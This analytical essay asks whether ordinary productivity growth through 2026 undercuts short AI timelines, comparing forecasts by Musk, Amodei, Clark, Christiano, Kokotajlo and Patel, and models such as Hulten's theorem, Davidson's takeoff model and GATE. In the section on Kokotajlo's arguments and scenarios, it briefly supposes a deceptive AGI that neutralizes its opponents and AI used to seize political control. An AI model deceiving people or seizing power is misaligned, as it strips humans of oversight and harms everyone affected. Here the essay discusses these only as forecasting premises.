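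The same unemployment rate is therefore consistent with productivity growth of anywhere from zero to 14%. Junior staff usually produce less per hour than senior staff, so dismissing them also raises average output per hour, even if the remaining staff are no more productive than before.

Productivity can also boom while employment stays healthy, as in Amodei's 90% example. If AI makes nine-tenths of a job instantaneous, a worker can do up to ten times as much of it, limited by the tenth that still needs a human. (Amodei connected this to Amdahl's law, a computer science rule about how the slowest part limits a whole system.) Low unemployment is therefore evidence against Amodei's warning about jobs, but only weak evidence against large productivity gains.

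### Musk on double-digit growth

Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, wrote on X on December 24, 2025, that "double-digit growth is coming within 12 to 18 months," in a post that ForkLog reproduces. He added that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years if "applied intelligence" was a proxy for economic growth, which he thought it should be. He made the double-digit forecast without conditions or hedging, and it is the only forecast here that would have required a dramatic change in the national statistics by now or very soon.

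Musk didn't define growth, but according to Webull, he was responding to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had been celebrating a report that US GDP grew at an annualized rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2025. So on the most generous reading, one quarter of 10% annualized growth, or a rise in GDP of about 2.4% in three months, would fulfill his forecast. A stricter reading would require GDP to be 10% higher than a year earlier.

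The generous reading is too loose because it would count the third quarter of 2020, when US GDP grew at an annualized rate of more than 30% as businesses reopened after lockdowns. Nobody attributed that growth to AI. On the stricter reading, if hours worked rose by 1%, labor productivity would have to grow by about 9% in a year, more than four times its recent rate.

The window for Musk's forecast runs from December 24, 2026 to June 2027, so it is slightly too early to call it wrong, though it very probably will be. In December 2025, Protothema's *Elon Musk* (2025) reported another of his forecasts, that explosive productivity gains from AI and robots would solve the US debt problem within three years, or by late 2028.

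A failed projection would be strong evidence against Musk's version of short timelines, in which growth rises sharply almost as soon as the technology improves, but only weak evidence against Kokotajlo's, in which growth stays ordinary until very late.

### Clark and Hassabis

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is much more cautious. In March 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him for his best estimate of US growth ten years out, and Clark answered 3% in his bear case and 5% in his bull case (Conversations with Tyler, *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, 2025). These are rates of total growth. Compared with the 2.2% average that Cowen suggested, they imply that AI would add 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points.

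Clark expected part of the economy to grow extremely fast, but from a small base, while large sectors such as healthcare adopted AI slowly. For example, if a sector making up 5% of the economy grows by 30% a year and everything else grows by 2%, total growth is 1.5 + 1.9 = 3.4%, near the bottom of Clark's range. He also thought AI researchers underestimate the physical world, where thousands of small problems add up. He mentioned robot hands that succeeded 60% of the time, which is too unreliable for a machine that might hold a baby. Clark said he would be wrong if AI could automate and build factories at a fast, compounding rate.

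He also admitted that he had consistently underestimated AI progress and might be doing so again. By June 2026 he was surprised that AI had "functionally automated all of coding", as he told Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast (The Transcript Desk, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*). He expected that in a year or two he would be showing policymakers a graph of some part of the economy where the line had suddenly turned steep. But he repeated that the economy is very big and takes a lot to move.

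Clark's range helps show what short timelines implied about growth. He helped found a company whose chief executive expects extremely powerful AI within a few years, and the interview was largely about AGI, yet his optimistic figure for 2035 was 5%. Someone who expected 5% growth in 2035 would hardly have been surprised by growth near 2% in 2026.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a much larger claim that is even harder to test. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that the change from AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe ten times faster. Together, those figures imply a hundred times the pace of change, but Hassabis was comparing historical upheavals, so it would be unreasonable to judge his claim as a GDP forecast.

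### Anthropic's estimate for current models

In November 2025 Anthropic calculated that then-current AI models could raise annual US labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points over ten years. Its researchers had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took with AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%.

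To get from tasks to the economy, they used Hulten's theorem, a standard result under which an improvement in one activity raises total output in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. In symbols:

total gain ≈ sum over all tasks of [occupation's share of wages × task's share of working time × ln(time without AI / time with AI)]

For example, Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If programmers earn 3% of all wages and AI cuts the time for that task by 80%, the task adds 0.03 × 0.23 × ln 5, or about 1.1%, to productivity. Spread over ten years, this is 0.11 percentage points a year. The researchers assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the conversations. Their total is about the same as if AI made 11% of all paid work five times as fast and the rest stayed the same.

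Anthropic had good reasons to call this calculation an exercise rather than a prediction. It assumes that every firm adopts AI within ten years and that AI doesn't improve after late 2025. It also relies on Claude's own estimates of how much time it saved. On a test set of 1,000 software tasks, Claude's time estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, close to the 0.50 for developers' own estimates. But the conversations didn't show how long people spent checking the work. Randomized trials have typically found smaller time savings, between 14% and 56%, and in some cases AI made people slower.

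Anthropic lowered its 1.8-point estimate in January 2026 to allow for tasks at which Claude fails. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) gives the new estimates as 1.2 points a year based on conversations in the Claude app and 1.0 based on use through Anthropic's programming interface. The Decoder describes this as a cut of about half, but only the lower estimate is close to that. Through the programming interface, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five. The conversations came from November 2025 and mostly involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, so better models have since made these success rates out of date. McCrory was still quoting the 1.8-point figure in June 2026.

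Neither version includes a projection for the period up to 2026. Gains that average 1.8 points a year over ten years could be smaller in the first few years, because firms usually adopt a technology slowly at first. If a tenth of the adoption took place in the first three years, the gain in those years would be about 0.6 points a year.

### The statements side by side

| Speaker and date | Measure | Deadline | Stated confidence or condition | Status in December 2026 |
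|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | "May" | Right about agents starting work; unclear on output |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI that works as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | "Probably" | Close on code, too early on the whole job |
| Clark, March 2025 | Total US growth of 3–5% a year | About 2035 | Bear and bull cases | Not due |
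| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment of 10–20%; half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | May 2026 to May 2030 | "Could" | Window open; unemployment was 4.2% in June |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | Change ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution | None | "Maybe" ten times faster | Untestable |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.8 points a year of extra labor productivity growth, later 1.0–1.2 | Ten-year average | If all firms adopt AI and it stops improving | Not a prediction |
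| Musk, December 2025 | Double-digit growth | December 2026 to June 2027 | None; stated flatly | Window not yet open |
| Musk, December 2025 | Triple-digit growth | About 2030 | "Possible", if intelligence is a proxy for growth | Not due |
| Amodei, January 2026 | GDP growth of 10–20% a year | None | "May be possible" | Untestable without a date |

### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

The obvious reason to discount these statements is that the speakers have a financial interest in being believed. Quartz mocked Amodei for delivering warnings from "a podium built out of venture capital". Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion in December 2025 to nearly $20 billion in March 2026, according to The Ringer (2026), and a company growing that fast benefits when investors expect it to transform the economy.

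Warnings about job losses can both hurt and help AI companies. They invite regulation and taxes, and Amodei himself proposed a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, which he noted was not in his economic interest. But telling employers that a product can replace their junior staff is also a good sales pitch, and Amodei gave the May 2025 interview after a day onstage promoting Claude's ability to code. By contrast, Altman said in March 2026 that almost every company making layoffs was blaming AI, whether or not AI was the reason, although he thought the threat to jobs was real (Fortune, 2026).

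Readers can allow for a speaker's commercial interest by asking how likely the speaker would have been to make the statement if it were false. For example, a chief executive might promise a boom 80% of the time if the company's private evidence pointed to one, and 60% of the time if it didn't. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.33, and the promise should raise a 30% belief in a boom only to about 36%. Clark's 3–5% deserves more weight than such a promise, because he was selling AI and had little to gain from an unexciting number.

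AI company leaders' forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year are worth taking seriously, even if the leaders profit from them, because they know things that outsiders don't. They see models before release and can watch how customers use them. Clark said in March 2025 that Anthropic had documents from the previous year predicting that Claude would be doing most of the company's coding at about that time, and that it was on the way there. In June 2026 he reported that the company's engineers were writing about eight times as much code as in 2021–2024.

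AI company leaders have a much smaller advantage when they forecast the whole economy. When Anthropic's engineers began producing eight times as much code, they broke the system that checks and merges it and had to stop to repair that system. This happened at a company with many AI experts and strong reasons to adopt AI quickly. A hospital would also have to deal with privacy law, insurers and old record systems, and running an AI company gives no special knowledge of how long that takes.

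## Whether short timelines require early productivity growth

Most short-timeline forecasters never said what productivity growth would be in 2026. Ordinary growth could still be strong evidence against their forecasts if short timelines imply an early rise in growth.

Some people argue that short timelines require early productivity growth. If AI will be able to do nearly all cognitive work by 2030, it should already be able to do much of it, because technology usually improves gradually. AI that does much of people's work should raise output per hour. So productivity growth should be climbing by now, and if it isn't, AI is probably not four years from matching people. When Kokotajlo wrote about GDP in 2020, he had already heard people say that transformative AI must be more than five years away, since otherwise AI would be adding at least a little to world growth.

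### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known version of the idea in 2018. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, and Christiano expected it to be slow. His test for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and likewise over eight years before it first doubles over two. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes the test in full.

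Even in Christiano's "slow" takeoff, the world economy would have to grow 19% a year to double in four years, about six times its usual rate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had reserved "slow takeoff" for one that lasted decades or centuries, and would have called Christiano's version moderate.

Christiano's main reason was that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of human-level AI would be almost as valuable. A company that can't build an AI accountant might build an AI that does half of an accountant's work, and many firms would buy it. AI would then transform the economy before it reached its full power.

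Someone can accept both slow takeoff and short timelines without expecting a visible rise in growth by 2026. Suppose world output grows 3% a year through 2026, then 6%, 12%, 18%, 27% and 30% in the next five years. Output doubles over the eight years from 2023 to 2030, and also over the four years from 2028 to 2031, before it has doubled in any two-year period. This meets Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, although growth in 2026 is ordinary.

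*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a short forum post, reaches a similar conclusion by dividing the economy into the part driven by AI and everything else. The AI part can grow very quickly for years and still be too small to affect GDP much until just before it dominates the economy. In reply, Christiano worked through a case where AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, because the total then rises from two to four times human output. Over the four years before that, AI output rises from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which nearly doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. Tripling every year is therefore roughly the dividing line between a slow takeoff and a fast one.

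The same arithmetic gives AI's effect on growth in each of the earlier years, if human output stays constant:

| Years left until AI output equals human output | AI output as a share of human output | Growth in total output that year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |

If AI output tripled each year and matched human output at the end of 2030, AI would add about 0.8 percentage points to growth in 2026. That would be a big effect if it lasted, but a single year of it would be hard to distinguish from the usual fluctuations. If AI output quadrupled each year and still matched human output at the end of 2030, AI would add only 0.3 points in 2026.

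Christiano thought the real path would probably be more gradual than this, because people and AI complement each other, so early AI can add more to output than it could produce alone, and because new computers take time to build. But he also thought AI's economic output was more than tripling each year. He had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, though nearly all of that probability was on takeoffs close to the line between fast and slow. He considered the 2030s the most likely period for transformative AI. Christiano, the most influential advocate of early growth, was therefore mostly describing a world in which transformative AI arrives after 2030 and weaker AI has more time to spread.

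### Patel on missing revenue

A more recent sceptical argument starts from how little businesses pay for AI. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) dismisses as "cope" the usual explanation that new technology takes a long time to spread. He borrows a comparison with skilled immigrants, who join firms and become useful without decades of delay. He argues that an AI that matched a person would be even easier to bring in, because it could read all of a company's files in minutes and an employer could copy an AI worker that had already proved itself instead of risking a bad hire.

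Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Patel reasons that firms would be willing to spend trillions on AI if it could do their jobs, yet AI companies' revenue is four orders of magnitude lower. He concludes that the models lack the abilities these jobs require, above all the ability to learn on the job. He gives the example of a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn to do that. Patel replied that people are valuable because nobody has to set up a new training process for every small task in every laboratory.

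His figure overstates the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $29 billion at the end of 2025, about three orders of magnitude less than, say, $30 trillion in wages. If revenue tripled every year, it would close a thousandfold gap in a little over six years. Patel expects slower growth, to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Growing from $29 billion to $300 billion in five years would take about 60% a year. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast revenue will grow, which can't be determined from its current level.

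A more basic problem is that low revenue in 2025 shows only that AI could not replace knowledge workers that year, and few people with short timelines had claimed it could. Patel's conclusion of "not by 2030" also depends on his judgment that human-level learning on the job may take another 5 to 10 years. He may well be right, but that is a forecast about research, and he would need to defend it even if AI companies were earning ten times as much. His own timelines are not very long, since he expects AGI in the next decade or two.

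Patel's reasoning even gives some support to the idea that growth could come late. If firms would adopt AI workers very quickly once they were good enough, growth could stay ordinary until shortly before such workers exist. He also notes that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so the economic effect might be "quite explosive" when AI matches them.

The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026) attributes the missing gains to slow adoption, the explanation that Patel rejects. Personal computers took years to raise productivity because firms first had to change how they did business. Much of the revival of the 1990s came from retailers, which used computers to transform logistics and inventory. Firms seem to have made few such changes with AI. The magazine reports a study by Ivan Yotzov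 of the Bank of England and colleagues in which executives used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labor productivity.

National productivity figures can't settle which explanation is right, because both predict small gains in 2026. Firms that have already reorganized around AI would provide better evidence. Small gains at those firms would support Patel's explanation, while large gains would suggest that slow adoption is causing the delay elsewhere.

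### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that growth is an effect of AI's abilities and follows them after a delay. He compared forecasting AI from past GDP to forecasting fossil fuel use from past global temperatures.

Kokotajlo wanted to forecast the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Like faster growth, this would result from AI's abilities after some delay, but it might require different abilities, and the two delays might differ by years. He put the burden of proof on anyone who thought faster growth and the point of no return would come at the same time.

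He gave several reasons why growth might come second:

- **Cost.** Automating millions of jobs requires AI that is cheaper than workers, but a single AI costing a million dollars a day might be enough to control a political faction.
- **Time.** Faster growth requires companies to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. Political and military takeovers can be quicker. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico.
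- **Secrecy.** Rival powers might keep their best AI to themselves.
- **Skills that arrive together.** AI might go from doing everything badly and expensively to doing everything well and cheaply, with little in between.
- **Faster research.** Much better AI might arrive before businesses had absorbed the previous generation.

The last reason has since become central to the thinking behind *AI 2027*. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years. Laws may also delay AI's economic effects. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, another forum post, suggests that governments might keep even very capable AI from changing housing or medicine, in which case GDP would understate what AI could do.

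Kokotajlo also appealed to history, noting that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was still roughly on its old trend. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated to about 1760, and he thought growth really picked up only around 1850. One reader replied that Britain already looked unusual in 1700, since its population had grown by 0.39% a year over the previous two centuries, several times the world's rate in the late Middle Ages. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought, and that the most advanced countries were a better place to look than the world as a whole. US productivity is therefore reasonable to examine, even for someone who accepts most of his argument.

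Some of his reasons are irrelevant to short timelines as defined here, which require AI that can do nearly all cognitive work. An AI that seized power through persuasion but couldn't do accounting would be a catastrophe, but it wouldn't meet that definition. The delay between AI gaining an ability and that ability producing growth is relevant, including the time it takes for AI to become cheap.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

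Kokotajlo illustrated the argument with two contrasting stories. He judged the speed of takeoff by what the world would be like before the point of no return, calling it slow if that world had accidents to learn from, widespread alarm, and many different AI systems and competing projects.

In one scenario, a slow takeoff still leads to a sudden jump in growth. Weaker AI is already very profitable, and everybody can see that something big is coming, but new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. A deceptive AGI needs much less time than that to neutralize potential opponents. By the time companies have deployed the robots and self-driving cars of a few years earlier, far more advanced technology has arrived. Annual world growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between.

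In the other story, takeoff is fast but growth rises gradually. A government and a leading technology company pool the country's biggest computing centers and build a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It's clever enough to neutralize its opponents but far too expensive to replace many workers. Legal restrictions and shortages of computing power further limit its use. World output therefore doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so the takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's test even though the decisive event came quickly.

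An AGI that cost $10,000 an hour to run would be a hundred times more expensive than a professional who costs $100 an hour. Even if its running cost fell tenfold every year, it would take two years to become competitive. During those years, AI could be capable of doing the professional's job with hardly any effect on the productivity statistics.

In both stories, growth is still ordinary when the first AGI is complete. This shows that short timelines and ordinary growth are compatible, but not that the combination is likely, because Kokotajlo chose the details to make the two fit together.

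### From 50% by 2032 to 8% growth by 2025

Kokotajlo also disagreed with people who told him that anyone who gave a 50% chance to transformative AI by 2032 should give nearly a 50% chance to world growth of 8% a year by 2025. They reasoned that transformative AI would push growth far above 8% and that progress is usually continuous.

The inference would have sharply lowered the probability of short timelines. Consider an example with 100 equally likely worlds, 50 of which get transformative AI by 2032. Of those 50, 45 have 8% growth by 2025, and none of the other worlds do. Actual world growth in 2025 was far below 8%, which rules out those 45 worlds. Only 5 of the remaining 55 get transformative AI by 2032, so its probability falls from 50% to about 9%.

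The figure of 8% had a plausible basis. Kokotajlo cites the researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as AI that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, or about 30% a year instead of 3%. If the growth rate rose by the same proportion every year from 3% in 2020 to 30% in 2032, it would be 7.8% in 2025.

But the smooth trend could instead be in AI's contribution to growth. Suppose that contribution doubles every year and reaches 27 points in 2032, which again makes total growth 30%. In 2025 the contribution would have been 27 / 2⁷, or about 0.2 points, and total growth would have been 3.2%. Progress is continuous in both cases, but the second seems more natural because there is no reason for other sources of growth to speed up along with AI.

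The inference also equates AI's potential effect with its actual effect. Cotra's definition concerns how much AI would speed up growth if people used it everywhere it was profitable, but actual use could come later or fall short. Matthew Barnett made a similar distinction in a discussion of AGI timelines published by Epoch AI, a research group. Even if AI matched people at everything and was fairly cheap to run, he was only 70% to 80% sure it would produce growth above 30% a year. At 75%, the middle of that range, a 50% chance of such AI by some date would give at most a 38% chance of such growth by then.

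Kokotajlo was therefore right to reject the inference, but his case against milder effects was weaker. He suggested that AI might have to automate something like 30% of the tasks people do to speed up growth, and that by then it might also be able to cause a point of no return. He later explained that by noticeably faster growth he meant 9% a year or more. Automation on a much smaller scale would show up in US statistics. If AI took over 3% of working time at negligible cost, and people spent the freed time on equally productive work, output per hour would rise about 3%. Over three years, that would add about one percentage point to annual productivity growth, which economists would notice. A short-timeline world could easily see that increase without growth getting anywhere near 9%.

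### What has happened since 2020

The least gradual version of short timelines, in which AI is useless until it is suddenly overwhelming, has matched events poorly. AI companies now earn tens of billions of dollars a year from models that still can't replace most workers. Kokotajlo conceded in 2020 that the value of leading AI companies was a significantly better measure than world GDP, and by that measure AI's economic importance has grown enormously.

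Economy-wide productivity shows much less sign of it. CSIS cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of US total factor productivity, which removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. It grew by only 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026. A good part of the contrast is due to how small AI revenue is relative to the economy. The $29 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning at the end of 2025 is about 0.1% of US GDP. If all their customers were American and gained three times what they paid, the benefit would still be only about 0.3% of GDP, built up over several years.

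So Christiano was right that people would pay for weaker AI, and Kokotajlo was right that GDP would be slow to register it.

Ordinary growth does little to support Kokotajlo's 2020 argument, however, even though the two are compatible. He said the point of no return could come before growth accelerated, at the same time, or years later, and these outcomes can't all be highly probable. Suppose ordinary growth through 2026 had a 60% probability under his argument and a 90% probability under a long-timeline view. The likelihood ratio would be 0.67, so ordinary growth would be mild evidence against his argument. Even if ordinary growth were certain under a short-timeline view, the ratio would be only 1 / 0.9, or 1.11, which would raise that view's probability from 30% to 32%.

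### The early- and late-diffusion variants

In one variant of short timelines, early diffusion, AI noticeably raises economy-wide productivity in the years before it matches people. In another, late diffusion, the gains come only once AI has matched people. Ordinary productivity growth in 2026 can therefore be strong evidence against early diffusion while being almost no evidence against late diffusion.

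Musk most clearly predicted early diffusion, with double-digit growth by mid-2027. The people who expected 8% growth by 2025 also belong in this group if they had short timelines. Christiano leans toward early diffusion, but only in the pre-2031 scenarios, which hold a minority of his probability. Kokotajlo and his co-authors predicted late diffusion in *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner also expected late diffusion because he thought integration work would delay the gains. Amodei is hard to place because he has predicted very fast growth without saying when. Patel and Barnett fit neither group because their central forecasts do not include the relevant change by 2030.

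In November 2025, three of the *AI 2027* authors published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI will spread about as gradually as electricity or the internet did. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust AI and build the systems it needs. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop where members of both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

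This is good evidence that the best-known short-timeline forecasters did not expect a boom by 2026, but weaker evidence about what a short-timeline world would look like. According to Asterisk, the three authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, so their prediction that the world would probably look much the same in early 2029 partly described worlds with later AGI. They also allowed that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, particularly if it spent a long time matching the best people at many jobs but not all.

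Late diffusion deserves more weight, partly because the most detailed forecasts describe it and Kokotajlo predicted it in 2021. Short timelines also leave firms little time to reorganize around weaker AI before much better AI replaces it. By Christiano's own arithmetic, most of the growth comes in the last two or three years.

Early diffusion still deserves substantial weight. Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote several of the late-diffusion forecasts, so they are not independent of one another, and he wrote his 2020 essay in response to people who kept predicting early growth. Useful AI has also arrived gradually, as Christiano expected, and an extra percentage point of productivity growth would require far less automation than the booms Kokotajlo argued against. A fair split is about two-thirds for late diffusion and one-third for early, though late diffusion could reasonably get anywhere from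 a half to four-fifths.

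## Turning the forecasts into expected growth figures

Short-timeline scenarios rarely include an estimate of how much AI would add to productivity growth by 2026, but many describe what AI can do, how widely people use it, or how much work it takes over. Economists have a standard method for turning such descriptions into a rough growth figure, though the result depends heavily on the guesses they use. According to AI Frontiers, published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%. Even economists using the same formula have produced estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

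### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, which Anthropic also used for its estimate of 1.8 points a year. In its simplest form, it is:

gain in TFP ≈ share of costs affected × saving on those costs

Suppose AI affects work that makes up 5% of the economy's costs, and saves 20% of the cost of that work. The gain is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. The economy can produce the same output with 1% less labor and equipment, or about 1% more output with the same labor and equipment. If the gain arrives evenly over four years, it adds 0.25 percentage points to annual growth over that period.

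The 5% usually comes from multiplying two guesses. If AI could help with 25% of all work but people use it for only a fifth of that work, it affects 5% of costs.

The theorem gives a one-time rise in the level of productivity, so anyone converting it into annual growth has to assume when the rise happens. If every firm adopted AI in the fourth year, the same 1% gain would add nothing to growth for three years and a full percentage point in the fourth. Once every firm had adopted it, growth would return to its old rate.

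The approximation works best when savings are small. If AI cuts the cost of a 5% activity by 80%, the economy saves 4%, provided people buy the same amount as before. If they buy five times as much at the lower price, the gain is about 0.05 × ln 5, or 8%. Anthropic's estimate used the logarithm, which implicitly assumes this larger increase in purchases.

Labor productivity usually rises by more than TFP because a business that becomes more productive finds it worthwhile to buy more equipment, which further raises output per hour. If wages are 60% of costs, a 1% gain in TFP eventually raises labor productivity by about 1.7% (1 ÷ 0.6). The effect is smaller at first because investment takes years to catch up.

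### A productivity figure for *AI 2027*

The most useful number in *AI 2027* for this purpose is the footnote in which AI does 25% of 2024's remote-work jobs by October 2027. Getting from there to productivity takes three assumptions: that jobs people can do remotely earn 40% of all wages, that wages are 60% of costs, and that AI does the work for a fifth of what people cost. The gain in TFP is then:

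0.25 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.80 ≈ 4.8%

The gain at the end of 2026, ten months earlier, depends on how fast AI was taking over work. If the amount of work AI did tripled every year, TFP would have been about 1.9% higher than without AI. It would have been 0.7% higher if that amount grew tenfold every year, as it might if progress sped up sharply during 2027. Averaged over 2023 to 2026, AI would have added between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Economists could easily miss an effect of 0.2 points and would probably still be arguing about one of 0.5.

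Most people with short timelines expect slower progress than this. If the world reaches the same stage two years later, in October 2029, tripling every year implies a gain of 0.2% by the end of 2026. Doubling every year implies 0.7%, because slower growth must start earlier to reach the same point. Either way, AI adds less than 0.2 points a year to TFP growth through 2026. The assumptions about wages and costs could each be off by a third without changing this result much.

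### Acemoglu against Aghion and Bunel

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise TFP by 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast 6.8%, or 0.68 points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs. Each forecast is the product of four numbers, and Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value for every one. The last column below starts with Acemoglu's result and shows how it changes as his inputs are replaced, one after another, with Aghion and Bunel's.

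| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 0.66% |
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Average cost saving on them | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labor's share of the value those tasks add | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel disagree with Acemoglu most about how much work AI could affect, a difference that triples the growth estimate. According to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Aghion and Bunel relied on estimates of what GPT-4 could do with additional software built around it. Acemoglu thought that most of the exposed tasks were low in value, or that AI couldn't yet do them reliably. Their disagreement about how many tasks are worth automating matters nearly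 as much, and more than doubles the estimate. They are closer on the saving per task, which researchers can measure in trials, and they almost agree on labor's share.

Neither forecast depends on AI matching people at everything, so competent economists can disagree by a factor of ten about AI's effect on productivity without disagreeing about timelines. AI could add noticeably to growth in the 2020s even if human-level AI is far off, so an extra half a percentage point a year from AI would not show that human-level AI was close.

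### The same formula with faster AI

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute in September, applies the same approach to three scenarios for 2030, without assigning them probabilities. In the substantial scenario, AI can help with 30% of the economy's tasks, people use it for those tasks 40% of the time, and each use lowers the log of the task's cost by 0.45, a cut of about 36%. With a labor share of 60%, TFP is higher by 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2%. The full model gives 2.9%, because the first-order formula slightly overstates large gains.

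Their extreme scenario is the closest to a short-timeline world. In it, by 2030 AI can help with half of all tasks, or about 80% of cognitive ones. AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and GDP grows 15.4% a year.

Yet the effect up to mid-2026 is small in all three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by then AI affected 14% of tasks and that people used it in 10% of instances of those tasks. The saving per use is 0.30 in the modest scenario and 0.45 in the extreme one. Multiplying these three figures together and by the labor share gives a rise in TFP of 0.25% to 0.38% since 2024. Labor productivity rises by more because automation shifts work to machines and attracts investment. Under the model's first-order equations, output per worker rises by about 0.6% in the modest scenario and 1.3% in the extreme one.

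Korinek and colleagues required all the scenarios to match the same measurements of AI use in mid-2026, so the scenarios could hardly differ much by then. This result therefore doesn't show that AI has little early effect on productivity in short-timeline worlds. The calculation estimates how much productivity to expect given how little firms were using AI, not whether so little use was itself surprising. Someone who expected human-level AI by 2030 might well have predicted in 2023 that people would be using AI for more than a tenth of the instances by now.

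The paper is still helpful on timing, because its scenarios barely diverge until after 2027. An economy headed for 15% growth in 2030 could look nearly the same in 2026 as one headed for 2.4%.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Some models produce far faster growth because they include a feedback loop. In one of the best known, published by the researcher Tom Davidson in 2023, spending on chips and algorithms produces better AI, which can do more tasks. That raises output and speeds up research, which leads to more chips and better algorithms. Davidson measured takeoff speed as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His central estimate was about three years.

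This result is a length of time, three years, so it gives no growth figure for 2023 to 2026, but it does suggest when the growth would come. While AI can do only a few percent of tasks, it adds little to output or research, and the feedback loop is weak. Most of the acceleration happens during the three years. If they ended in 2030, they would begin in 2027, after the period for which we have data.

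### Epoch AI's GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) describes a later model with a similar loop. One part turns investment into computing power and better algorithms, another turns those into automated tasks, and a third turns automated tasks into output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Epoch AI took one setting from Davidson, who had found that computing power per dollar grew about five times as fast as cumulative spending on chip research.

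GATE's simulation starts in 2025, so it doesn't cover 2023 or 2024. On its default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report this figure and call it extremely unlikely to be correct, though they helped to present the model. They give no figure for 2025 or 2026. If growth started at a normal 3% in 2025 and rose by the same proportion each year, it would be about 8% in 2026. If it rose in a straight line, it would be 13%. Both 2026 figures are interpolations rather than results of the model, but either would be more than double the normal rate.

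In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that output in the average sector would have to grow that fast, and that the world economy includes people who mine ore by hand.

Ordinary growth in 2026 does not by itself refute GATE or count against short timelines. In the model's default run, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of everything it produces. Actual investment was far lower. A single all-knowing planner makes the investment decisions in GATE, and it spends heavily because it is certain that AI will eventually automate every task. The predicted growth did not occur partly because this investment did not happen, and investment could have fallen short whether timelines were short or long.

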